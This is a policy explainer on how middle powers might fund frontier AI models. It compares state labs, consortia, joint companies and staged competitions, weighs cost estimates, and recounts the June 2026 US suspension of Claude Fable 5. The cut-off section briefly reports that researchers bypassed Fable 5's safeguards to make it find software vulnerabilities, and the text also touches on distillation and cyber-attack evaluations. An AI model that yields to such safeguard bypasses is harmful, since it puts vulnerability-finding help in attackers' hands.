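# State-Backed National Frontier AI Programmes: Existing Labs or New Institutions?

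## What is a state-backed frontier-model programme, and why do governments want one?

A state-backed frontier-model programme is a government's attempt to obtain a frontier AI model and keep some control over it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The government may pay for the work, own part of the organisation that does it, or let that organisation use public supercomputers.

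Companies in the United States and China make nearly all such models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from them. Most of the governments now considering a programme are therefore middle powers (states or blocs with substantial resources but no leading frontier developer), such as France, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Their politicians often speak of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can keep using and controlling without another state's permission.

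### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone who has the weights and the network's design has the whole working model.

Developers set most of those numbers in pretraining. They feed the network trillions of words of text and computer code, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Repeating this for months on tens of thousands of chips produces a network that can continue almost any document but is a poor assistant.

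Post-training turns the network into a usable product. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then they set it tasks, score its attempts (by human judgement or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly), and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The developer then has to serve the model to users, a stage called inference. Every reply takes computing power, so the developer keeps paying for inference as long as the model has users.

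The final training run is only part of the work. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on what it would take for middle powers to reach the frontier, calls the low training costs often quoted for Chinese models "wildly misleading". Those figures leave out the experiments researchers run to find out what works and the coding agents labs use internally to speed up their research.

All of this needs compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power used to train and run models. Grants of compute are usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, provides 2.4 million GPU-hours a day and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. Adding power and cooling can take years. Developers also need good data that they have a legal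 right to use, and experienced staff. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of development cost, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that money alone does not buy the know-how the leading labs have accumulated. Single training runs are on course to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

### Who leads in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the leading public model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. It is a closed model, meaning customers send requests to Anthropic's service and never hold the model's weights, or trained parameters. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. The gap between the best closed and best open-weight models matters a great deal to a middle power because it determines how capable a model the country could run at home immediately, without training its own.

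Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that scores models of different dates on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, scored 337, compared with 368 for Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The lag grows by a day for every day without a new open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

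Other measurements put open models somewhat further behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public scores therefore probably overstate open models' abilities a little. All these figures compare open models with closed models already on the market. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is longer, by an amount that outsiders don't know.

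### The June 2026 cut-off of Fable 5

Until the summer of 2026, the worry that Washington might switch off an ally's AI was hypothetical. Then, for nearly three weeks, it wasn't.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners received it, for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees.

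Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, although Lutnick had not ordered it to turn them off. The order took effect immediately, and the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses and government users in allied countries losing access without warning or any contractual remedy.

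The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same ones. In the letter, Lutnick warned more broadly that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026), by Reuters reporters who saw a copy of the letter, also quotes an export-control expert who said that Commerce had never used this power before. Anthropic complained that it had received no specifics.

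The order's legal basis was shaky. Export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a Fable user gets replies to prompts without ever seeing weights or source code, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). None of this helped anyone who depended on the model, because Anthropic complied within hours and a lawsuit against the order came eleven days later.

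On 26 June, Commerce allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet the conditions.

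Woodward and Rogoyski think the nineteen days should matter a lot to other governments. The order showed that a government can withdraw a model by administrative letter, with no published criteria and, at first, no exception for allies. Leicht finds the absence of hostile intent even more worrying. In his view, US officials were dealing with a domestic cybersecurity problem and barely thought about allies, so the allies had nothing to negotiate over.

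The interruption is less worrying because it was short, older models kept working, and American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong interest in keeping foreign customers connected. By December, anyone could also download two models that matched or beat Fable 5 on Raschka's index. But these downloads only protect a country against losing last summer's model, and the labs' commercial interest did not prevent the June order. The episode has remained a political issue. In October, *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) still described it as adding to Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

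### What governments hope to gain

Governments want secure access to frontier models, a motive that events in June 2026 made vivid. The precedent most often in mind is satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski think the parallel is close, but a national AI programme gives a state less independence than Galileo gave Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about seventy per cent of sovereign AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A state that builds its own data centres and fills them with American chips has mostly replaced dependence on one supplier with dependence on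 another.

A weaker version of the same motive is bargaining power. States that control frontier models can restore access selectively and attach terms, as when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership with the United States. A government with a tolerable model of its own can hold out longer for better terms. Governments can also have other sources of leverage. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises the views of more than a hundred experts, who pointed to the EU's market size, regulatory strength and industrial base. These views are not the Commission's official position.

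The national security argument is mainly about cyber defence. Attackers already use capable models, so defenders who lose access to theirs fall behind. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the June cut-off had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Open-weight models are a poorer substitute here than their general scores suggest. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It never gained full control over what code the target runs, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 out of 41. Leicht describes a more extreme worry, that frontier systems could become powerful enough to threaten the state's monopoly on violence. If that is right, a country without such a system is at the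 mercy of whoever has one. This is probably the biggest disagreement in the debate, and no study of institutions can settle it because it is about the future of the technology.

Language and culture are a more modest concern and much cheaper to address. Mozilla notes that te reo Māori has almost no commercial market, but a New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for it under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. India supports Sarvam, a family of Indian-language models that schools and health services use.

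Another motive is industrial policy. Governments hope that a domestic developer will bring skilled jobs, tax revenue and better tools for local firms. Dependence also has an economic cost, as some businesses that had built Fable 5 into their daily operations stopped mid-task when it disappeared. Leicht adds that a state that funds a successful lab could own a valuable stake in it.

The last motive is public accountability. A government can audit a model properly only if it can see how the developers made it, and private labs show outsiders little of this. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. This is an achievement in openness, though the model is nowhere near the frontier.

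### Four different aims

Politicians tend to use "sovereign AI" for at least four aims. These aims call for different models, so a founding document that lists all of them leaves the programme's purpose undecided.

A government may want to match the frontier, which means having a model as good as the best American or Chinese one and keeping up as those improve. Only this aim addresses the fear that the best system gives its owner a decisive advantage. Leicht doubts that any single middle power could manage it, and sketches a coalition that would spend roughly $500 billion over four years. He acknowledges that some readers will take his plan as proof that it can't work.

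Or it may settle for being a fast-follower, a developer that aims to stay a few months behind the frontier. Following is easier than leading because better algorithms alone halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a leading model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers (Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this to its models). If being a few months behind is good enough for a country's hospitals, ministries and software firms, this aim covers most of what secure access requires. But a state programme with this aim also faces its most awkward comparison, because it has to beat an open-weight model that is three months behind the frontier and free to download.

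Building a national or public-service model is a different undertaking, which succeeds if the model works well in the country's languages, public bodies can run it on machines they control, and someone can inspect it. Developers often build one by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost in single-digit millions of dollars per model. Such a model does little for a cyber-defence agency facing frontier-level attackers, and its sponsors create problems for themselves by announcing it as a rival to the leading labs.

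Finally, a government can fund research into a different technical approach, in the hope that today's methods will stop improving or that a better or safer one exists. Some of the Commission's experts favoured backing a few such high-risk projects. Leicht thinks the hope has some basis but calls it a long shot, because a rival with far more compute and talent would probably find the new approach first. Such a programme can be worthwhile but may produce no usable model for years, and until then it gives no protection against another June 2026.

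After choosing an aim, the government needs a vehicle, the organisation through which it has the model built. This can be a company, a public lab, a consortium or a joint venture. The government can use an existing lab, meaning a developer that already trains large models before the programme begins, or found a new institution. With an existing lab, the state might become the anchor customer, a buyer whose large early contract makes a supplier viable. It might also take a golden share, which gives it a veto over named decisions such as a sale abroad. The government can put off the choice by running a staged competition, in which it funds several teams and drops some after each evaluation. An existing lab has a working team, but also investors and habits that the government did not choose. A new institution can have whatever mission and owners the government likes, but it starts without having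 trained a model. Who should build the model for each of the four aims?

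## What kinds of vehicle can a government choose?

The organisation that builds the model can take six main forms, but people use the names loosely. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists the Swiss project behind the open model Apertus as a national lab, though universities and a supercomputing centre run it together. It is more useful to compare vehicles by asking who pays, who employs the researchers, who owns the chips, who owns the trained weights, who can dismiss the leadership, and what is left if the programme ends. Whoever holds the weights has the current model, but needs researchers and chips to build the next one.

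### The six vehicles

A state lab is part of a government body or wholly owned by the state. One example is Spain's Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which trained the Salamandra language models. The public budget funds the lab, and the public body owns the machines and model weights, so ownership is simple. Hiring is harder because AI companies pay more. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most US government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more.

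In a research consortium, several universities and public research centres agree to build a model together. Each keeps its own staff and management, so no one can dismiss the whole leadership. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that also includes some companies, works this way. The members divide a grant from a public funder and usually train the model on a public supercomputer. Tan and colleagues object that a competitive developer needs one focused product strategy, whereas a consortium of twenty members tends to have twenty research agendas and a fixed budget.

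A joint company is a new company in which one or more states hold shares alongside private partners. The usual precedent is Airbus, which France and Germany created to compete with American aircraft makers and which Britain and Spain later joined. The states and partners provide the capital, the company employs the researchers and owns the model weights, and a board that answers to the shareholders can dismiss the chief executive. Leicht would bar governments from withdrawing their equity early, so a state that left would lose its initial contribution. The closest current example is Japan's Noetra, although its investors are 44 companies and organisations and the state's influence over it comes from a contract.

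A government can back an existing lab, such as France's Mistral, with equity investment, grants, compute or purchase contracts while leaving it in private hands. Shares can give the state votes in the company. A grant pays for an agreed piece of work. Time on a public supercomputer lowers the lab's bills, but the state keeps the chips. A purchase contract provides the government with a service only while the contract runs. None of these gives the state the model weights unless the agreement includes them.

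Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, is running a Europe-wide competition that eliminates teams after each round. *SPRIND Next Frontier AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, gives the budget as €125 million for up to ten teams over 24 months. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* offers up to €25 million per team. Ten teams at the maximum would cost twice the budget, so SPRIND must drop teams early or pay most of them much less. In autumn 2028 it will name up to three winners and support each in raising up to €1 billion from investors, which is separate from the prize money. Silicon Forward's *€125M Non-Dilutive Funding* reports that SPRIND takes no equity in the teams. The competition only selects teams, so each team still needs one of the other legal forms.

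The last option is nationalisation or forced merger, in which the state takes over an existing lab or compels several to combine. Unlike an ordinary buy-out, this does not require the owners' consent. The nearest current example is the partial "soft nationalisation" that Leicht expects the United States to continue by taking equity stakes in its labs and tying them closely to the intelligence agencies. A government that took full control of a lab would get the weights and any chips the lab owned. It would not automatically get chips that the lab rented, and it could not make the researchers stay.

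The table gives the usual answers for each vehicle. A contract can change many of them.

| Vehicle | Who pays | Who employs the researchers | Who owns the chips | Who owns the weights | Who can dismiss the leadership | If the programme ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State lab | The public budget | The state or its public body | The state | The state | The responsible minister or public board | Staff and machines move to other public work |
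| Research consortium | Public grants and the members' own budgets | Each member separately | Public computing centres | The members, who often publish them | Each member, for its own staff only | The team disperses; published weights remain available |
| Joint company | States and private partners, as shareholders | The company | The company or its cloud supplier | The company | The board, on behalf of the shareholders | The shareholders refinance, sell or close it |
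| Backed existing lab | Private investors and customers, with state support | The lab | The lab or its cloud supplier; the state, for time on public machines | The lab | The lab's board; the state only if it has enough votes | The lab continues on other income, finds a buyer or fails |
| Staged competition | A public agency, then investors in the winners | Each team | Each team or its supplier | Each team, unless the rules differ | Each team's owners; the agency can only drop the team | Teams keep what they built and look for other money |
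| Nationalisation or forced merger | The treasury, including any compensation to owners | The state-controlled lab | The lab, apart from rented chips | The lab, and so the state | The government | The state keeps, sells or closes the lab |

### A new company with experienced teams

Noetra is legally a new company, but much of what matters about it is not new. It leads the development side of FRONTia, a Japanese state programme to build a multimodal model, one that handles images, video and sound as well as text. The eventual aim is AI that can control robots. The public research institute AIST leads a parallel exploratory track, according to GENIAC (2026), a Japanese government scheme for AI developers. The programme therefore combines a company with a state lab.

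Japan has committed one trillion yen, including 387.3 billion in the first year, according to IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026). The money goes through NEDO, a state research agency, which commissions the work, pays for it and has a claim on the results. NEDO's basic plan for the programme, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, gives two reasons for not simply subsidising a private project. Private Japanese companies would struggle to buy enough chips on their own, and the market for a domestic general-purpose model is hard to predict because it depends on outside events, such as another government applying its export controls abroad.

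Most of the researchers come from organisations that already build models. Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* describes a team centred on engineers on loan from Noetra's investors, AIST and other participants. Preferred Networks (2026), a Japanese AI developer that has invested in Noetra, is one of the organisations lending engineers. IDC reports that the person who led the Japanese model Sarashina manages Noetra, while the head of Preferred Networks leads the joint research. The selection rules encouraged applicants to recruit experienced model builders. In its call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), NEDO told reviewers to judge whether a team had enough experience of building foundation models from scratch and of running large numbers of GPUs.

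Noetra will start on machines that Japan-based providers operate. It also plans its own cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, due to start running in June 2028. Its first contract period with NEDO ends in March 2028, so the state must decide whether to renew before the cluster is running. Who will own the chips depends on how Noetra pays for them. Under NEDO's general rules, the agency owns equipment that a company buys with commission money if it costs at least 500,000 yen and lasts at least a year. When the project ends, the company normally has to buy the equipment at its remaining book value. If those rules cover the cluster, Noetra will need a large amount of cash at the end of the project to keep it.

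Ownership of the weights is less clear than it should be, given that they are the main product. The call for proposals plans for NEDO to hold the intellectual property, because the model should be infrastructure for a wide range of Japanese businesses and not one company's exclusive product. The special contract terms, NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026), transfer patents and the copyright in programs and databases to the agency free of charge, but they don't mention trained weights by name. The weights might count as a program or a database, or they might count as know-how, which passes to NEDO only once the agency has consulted the developer and specified what it wants. The ambiguity may matter less in practice, because the programme also aims to supply the weights widely to Japanese developers and users.

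Noetra's board and shareholders decide whether to dismiss its managers, as in other companies. NEDO controls the budget. Outside experts review the project every year, and NEDO can then change the work, cut the funding or stop the project. IDC sees the shareholders as the main danger. The model needs their factory and field data, which they regard as confidential, and in return each may want the model to suit its own products, which could make it "optimal for no one".

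The choice between existing labs and new institutions combines the question of whether a team has built large models before with the separate question of whether its owners and rules are new. For Noetra, the answer to both is largely yes. It is less inexperienced than a new institution usually is, but it still has to get people from rival companies to work as one team.

### Other positions between existing and new

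An existing lab can set up a ring-fenced public subsidiary, a separate unit with its own accounts and assets. This keeps state money and state-owned model weights apart from the parent's business. The state could own the unit's weights while the parent supplied the managers and researchers.

The United States has long used a similar arrangement outside frontier AI. In a federally funded research and development centre, a government agency sponsors a laboratory and an outside organisation runs it. Caltech, a private university, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, which sets the laboratory's strategic goals and assigned it to build and operate the Perseverance Mars rover. The nonprofit MITRE runs a cybersecurity centre sponsored by the Commerce Department. Staff at these centres fall outside civil service hiring rules, which is why FAS wants the department to sponsor another one for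 AI. It would evaluate models rather than train frontier ones.

Setting up a centre has recently typically taken about 18 months from the first announcement, according to FAS, which is slow by the standards of AI. A public subsidiary of a frontier lab would also share techniques with the products its parent sells, a problem that a Mars laboratory mostly doesn't have. Separate accounts can track money and chips, but they can't stop researchers from using what they learn in public work when they do commercial work, or the reverse.

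Proposals for multinational projects also fall at different points on the scale. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could probably assemble enough compute for frontier models within a few years by coordinating their existing, planned and attainable capacity. They would still need to choose which organisation would use it.

Tan and colleagues would build a "Public AI Company" from existing bodies. Each country would contribute a national champion such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public lab, a regional coalition or a new partnership. The shared company would handle pretraining and product strategy. The national bodies would remain, much like flag-carrying airlines, and each would adapt and run its own version of the model. Tan and colleagues advise starting with four labs rather than twenty, and they leave the legal form open, from an Airbus-style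 merger to a looser federation.

Leicht's project would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but keep very little else of those companies, because they have not reached the frontier and, he thinks, top researchers regard them as failed players. He guesses that buying the useful half of the sector would cost about $25 billion. The two plans would employ many of the same people, but they differ on whether the existing companies are an asset worth keeping or part of the reason middle powers have fallen behind. The answer probably varies from company to company.

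### Two hard cases

A government can buy a minority stake in an AI company through a state-owned investment fund, as the UK does with its Sovereign AI Fund. The fund has £500 million and invests up to £10 million at a time in British start-ups, on market terms. A £10 million investment would buy about one per cent of a company worth £1 billion. The company stays in the private sector. It still employs the researchers and owns the weights, and its board still chooses the chief executive.

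The company therefore belongs with the backed existing labs. Some of the fund's start-ups may be too young to have trained a large model, so "existing lab" describes them loosely, but the answers in that row of the table still apply. Those answers would change if the fund acquired most of the votes, making the company state-controlled, or held a golden share over particular decisions.

A private start-up that trains its model entirely on a public supercomputer is harder to classify. The model could reasonably be called partly public, because the state owns the chips and has paid what may be the largest single cost. But owning the computer does not make the state an owner of the model. Unless the terms of access prevent it, the start-up can keep its weights secret, sell them, or sell itself.

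Finland's Silo AI was a similar case. According to Tan and colleagues, it had support from Finnish and EU supercomputing resources before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. The supercomputer remained public after the sale. By the table's questions, Silo was also a backed existing lab, supported largely with computing time.

The UK fund combines both kinds of help, since it also offers each start-up as many as a million fully funded GPU-hours on public machines. That is generous for a young company, but a frontier-scale cluster of 100,000 chips would use up the full million in ten hours.

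## What does reaching the frontier cost, and is a cheaper programme worth having?

Matching the frontier is by far the most expensive of the four aims. In June 2026 Leicht estimated that it would cost about $500 billion over four years, for a single project that the EU, Canada and Australia would jointly fund and run much like a private lab. He says he is not an expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", but he expects the order of magnitude to be right.

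### What the $500 billion would buy

| Item | Cost over four years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and buildings to house them |
| Interim compute | $25 billion | Rented clusters and repurposed public supercomputers, until the new sites open |
| Energy | $13 billion | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for power stations and grid connections |
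| Staff | $65 billion | Roughly 3,150 people, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving their current labs |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Other labs' coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Existing firms | $25 billion | About half of the middle powers' AI sector |
| Political support | $80 billion | Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** | |

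More than half the money goes on chips and data centres. Leicht starts from the computing capacity that one major American lab already has scheduled, reasoning that the project would serve fewer customers but might do more research. The price works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its share of the building. The big American cloud companies pay less, but a newcomer would have to pay extra for experienced builders and for chips that other buyers already want. The power requirement of 5 to 6 gigawatts comes to 1.7–2 kilowatts per chip, roughly in line with the 1.3–1.8 kilowatts implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a 100,000-chip cluster.

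The $3 billion electricity budget looks too low. Running 5 to 6 gigawatts for a year takes 44 to 53 terawatt-hours, and the project would use about twice that in total if the chips arrived at a steady rate over four years. The budget would cover this only at around $30 per megawatt-hour, and European industry usually pays far more. But even at three times that price, the extra $6 billion would hardly change the project's total cost.

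Leicht's staff budget contains two errors. He allots $10 billion to about 150 senior researchers, but at his rate of $5–8 million a year each, they would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. He also gives a staff total of $65 billion, but his four costs add up to $62.5 billion: $2.5 billion for seven founders, $10 billion for the senior researchers, $40 billion for some 3,000 technical staff and $10 billion for forfeited shares. With both corrections, staff would cost $55.5–57.3 billion and the whole project $477–503 billion, so his headline figure still holds.

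The $40 billion for technical staff affects the total more. It comes to $3.3 million per person per year, in cash, because the project can't offer shares that staff would expect to make them rich. If people would work for half that, the project would save $20 billion.

The $80 billion for political support would go towards cheaper industrial electricity, regions that host data centres, and dividends for the people hit hardest by the project's progress. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes". None of it would pay for training models, and much of it would stay in the members' own economies. A coalition could leave out this spending if it thought its voters would tolerate the project anyway, but the rest would still cost more than $400 billion.

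A bigger problem is that the estimate leaves out the chips needed to meet a sudden surge in demand. Leicht assumes that the project will serve few users for most of the four years, which is partly why one lab's worth of chips is enough. But the project is meant for a situation in which Washington might cut off access, and then every hospital, bank and ministry in the coalition would want the new model at once. The project could switch chips from research to inference, but that would slow its research.

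The spending would also continue after the four years. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch, but that such a model "helps for about three months" before competitors surpass it. American labs pay for the next model with revenue from the last. Martens (2024), a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, judged the cost of catching up prohibitive for EU budgets and said Europe lacks the large-scale business outlets a frontier developer needs. Leicht expects governments to subsidise the lab at first and perhaps to push their own companies to use it.

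### How this compares with what the leading labs spend

Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, roughly half a per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht compares it to the special debt packages Germany has taken on alone.

The leading labs operate on a similar scale. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. That is $15 billion a year for one cluster, and Anthropic has other suppliers. At that price, the $25 billion for interim compute would last twenty months. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasts that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion. OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre programme, at $500 billion, or more than $100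 billion a year. The coalition would be paying about what this one company has announced. OpenAI may not spend the full sum, and Stargate is also meant to serve paying customers, but the comparison suggests that Leicht has not exaggerated wildly.

### The Oxford blueprint's much lower figures

Abecassis and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion in a blueprint that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. They claim that the middle powers' pooled compute would "likely" be enough for frontier models.

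These cost projections extend past trends. The leading training run in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, cost about $480 million. Such costs have grown 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate the leading run would cost $1.15 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The leading cluster cost $3 billion in 2025. If cluster costs grow 1.9-fold a year, its successor in 2028 would cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that without much difficulty.

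Leicht's budget for chips and data centres is about fourteen times as large, mainly because he counts every chip a lab would need over four years, including those for failed experiments, post-training and its own coding agents. The blueprint's figures cover one run and one cluster. They exclude salaries, and Abecassis and colleagues note that a leading lab may undertake several such projects in a year.

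The projections also look low compared with recent spending. They put the purchase price of the leading cluster of 2026 at $5.7 billion, and Anthropic pays that much in rent for Colossus in less than five months. Rent includes electricity, upkeep and a premium for scarcity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the blueprint's notes also include much higher forecasts. For example, Anthropic's chief executive expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

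In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had combined AI computing power equal to 79,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as a standard measure), less than a single 100,000-chip cluster. China had the equivalent of 231,000 and the United States 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues rely mostly on planned machines, above all five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If all five opened on time and were used entirely for one project, it would have half a million chips, a sixth of Leicht's number. Nearly all of those chips would come from American companies.

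The blueprint makes two further arguments that less money could be enough. First, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France spent less and got results "below but comparable to" the frontier. That is good evidence that fast-following works, but the blueprint rejects that strategy. Second, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. This figure includes people born in Toronto or Paris who have spent their careers in California, and citations are a poor guide to who can run a large training project today. Still, if even a few dozen such people came home for reasons other than money, Leicht's staff budget would shrink.

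The two estimates conflict less than their totals appear to. Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take "significantly more" investment. Their figures support the claim that pooled resources could produce one model near the frontier, while Leicht estimates the cost of an organisation that reaches the frontier and stays there.

### What governments have offered so far

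Most public help comes as GPU-hours, and the numbers sound large. A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing an annual grant of GPU-hours by 8,760 gives the number of GPUs it would keep running all year.

| Offer or cluster | GPU-hours in a year | Chips running all year | Share of 3 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK award to the start-up Cosine | 500,000 | 57 | 0.002% |
| Largest grant from the UK's Sovereign AI Fund | 1 million | 114 | 0.004% |
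| EFAI, the EU's planned frontier AI initiative | 100 million | 11,400 | 0.4% |
| Jupiter, Germany's largest public supercomputer | 210 million | 24,000 | 0.8% |
| Noetra's planned cluster in Japan | 241 million | 27,500 | 0.9% |
| One 100,000-chip gigafactory | 876 million | 100,000 | 3.3% |
| Leicht's project, fully built | 26 billion | 3 million | 100% |

The comparison is rough because a new chip does several times as much work in a GPU-hour as an old one. Noetra's Rubin chips, for example, are a generation newer than the Blackwells in Leicht's plan.

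At Leicht's price of $92,000–100,000, a chip that runs continuously for four years costs $2.60–2.90 an hour, before electricity. At that rate, EFAI's 100 million hours are worth around $260–290 million a year, and Cosine's 500,000 hours about $1.4 million. EFAI's hours would therefore cover a little over half of the leading training run of 2025, or about a quarter of the blueprint's projected run for 2026.

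EFAI's allocation is more useful for following the frontier than for reaching it. The compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, so a competent team in late 2026 should be able to match a model from the summer of 2025 with about a quarter of the compute it originally took. This would cost about $120 million and leave enough of EFAI's hours for many experiments. But the model would be about a year and a half behind the frontier, and anyone can download one that is only three or four months behind.

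The sums proposed in Britain are also small compared with the cost of reaching the frontier. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's plan at £1.1 billion, which would rent Colossus for about five weeks. Woollacott's (2026) *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* reports that a group of technology executives asked for £20 billion in an open letter in September. That is about a twentieth of Leicht's total. It could pay for a serious fast-follower but not for a frontier lab, so whether it would be well spent depends on what a fast-follower would be useful for.

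### The dispute over fast-followers

Leicht thinks a state project to build a fast-follower doesn't make sense in any plausible future. If the United States restricts access to its best models, a follower can't query them, so it can't distil them or even tell what they are able to do. A second-rate model would also be of little use if winning economic and military contests requires the restricted ones. If the United States keeps selling access, a country is better off buying the best model and spending the savings on putting it to use.

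He also argues that a follower would fall further behind each year. AI agents already do much of the work inside the leading labs, and those labs may keep their best agents for themselves, which would leave a follower with worse ones.

Abecassis and colleagues object to fast-following too, for partly different reasons. They expect leaders to reinvest revenue that followers never earn. They also point out that an economy running on second-best models is less efficient throughout, and that the subsidies never end.

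The weak point in Leicht's argument is that access can be partial, as it has been so far. The June order covered two models for nineteen days, and older ones kept working. On 26 June, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States. When restrictions are short or cover only the newest systems, a follower still has access to most of the frontier. A model some months old is good enough for running a tax office or a hospital, but not for cyber defence. In the July tests, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which suggests that a model slightly behind the frontier overall can be far behind in cyber defence.

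A fallback is also insurance, which is worth buying even when disaster is unlikely. Suppose a government sees a one-in-ten chance each year of losing access. A programme that costs $300 million a year, about the value of EFAI's computing time, pays for itself if it would save at least $3 billion each time that happens. Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, so at the same odds it would have to save $1.25 trillion. It might also earn revenue and leave its owners with a valuable company, and Leicht has in mind losses that are hard to price, such as a state losing the ability to defend itself. But a government would have to believe it faces losses of that kind to prefer the large project to the small one.

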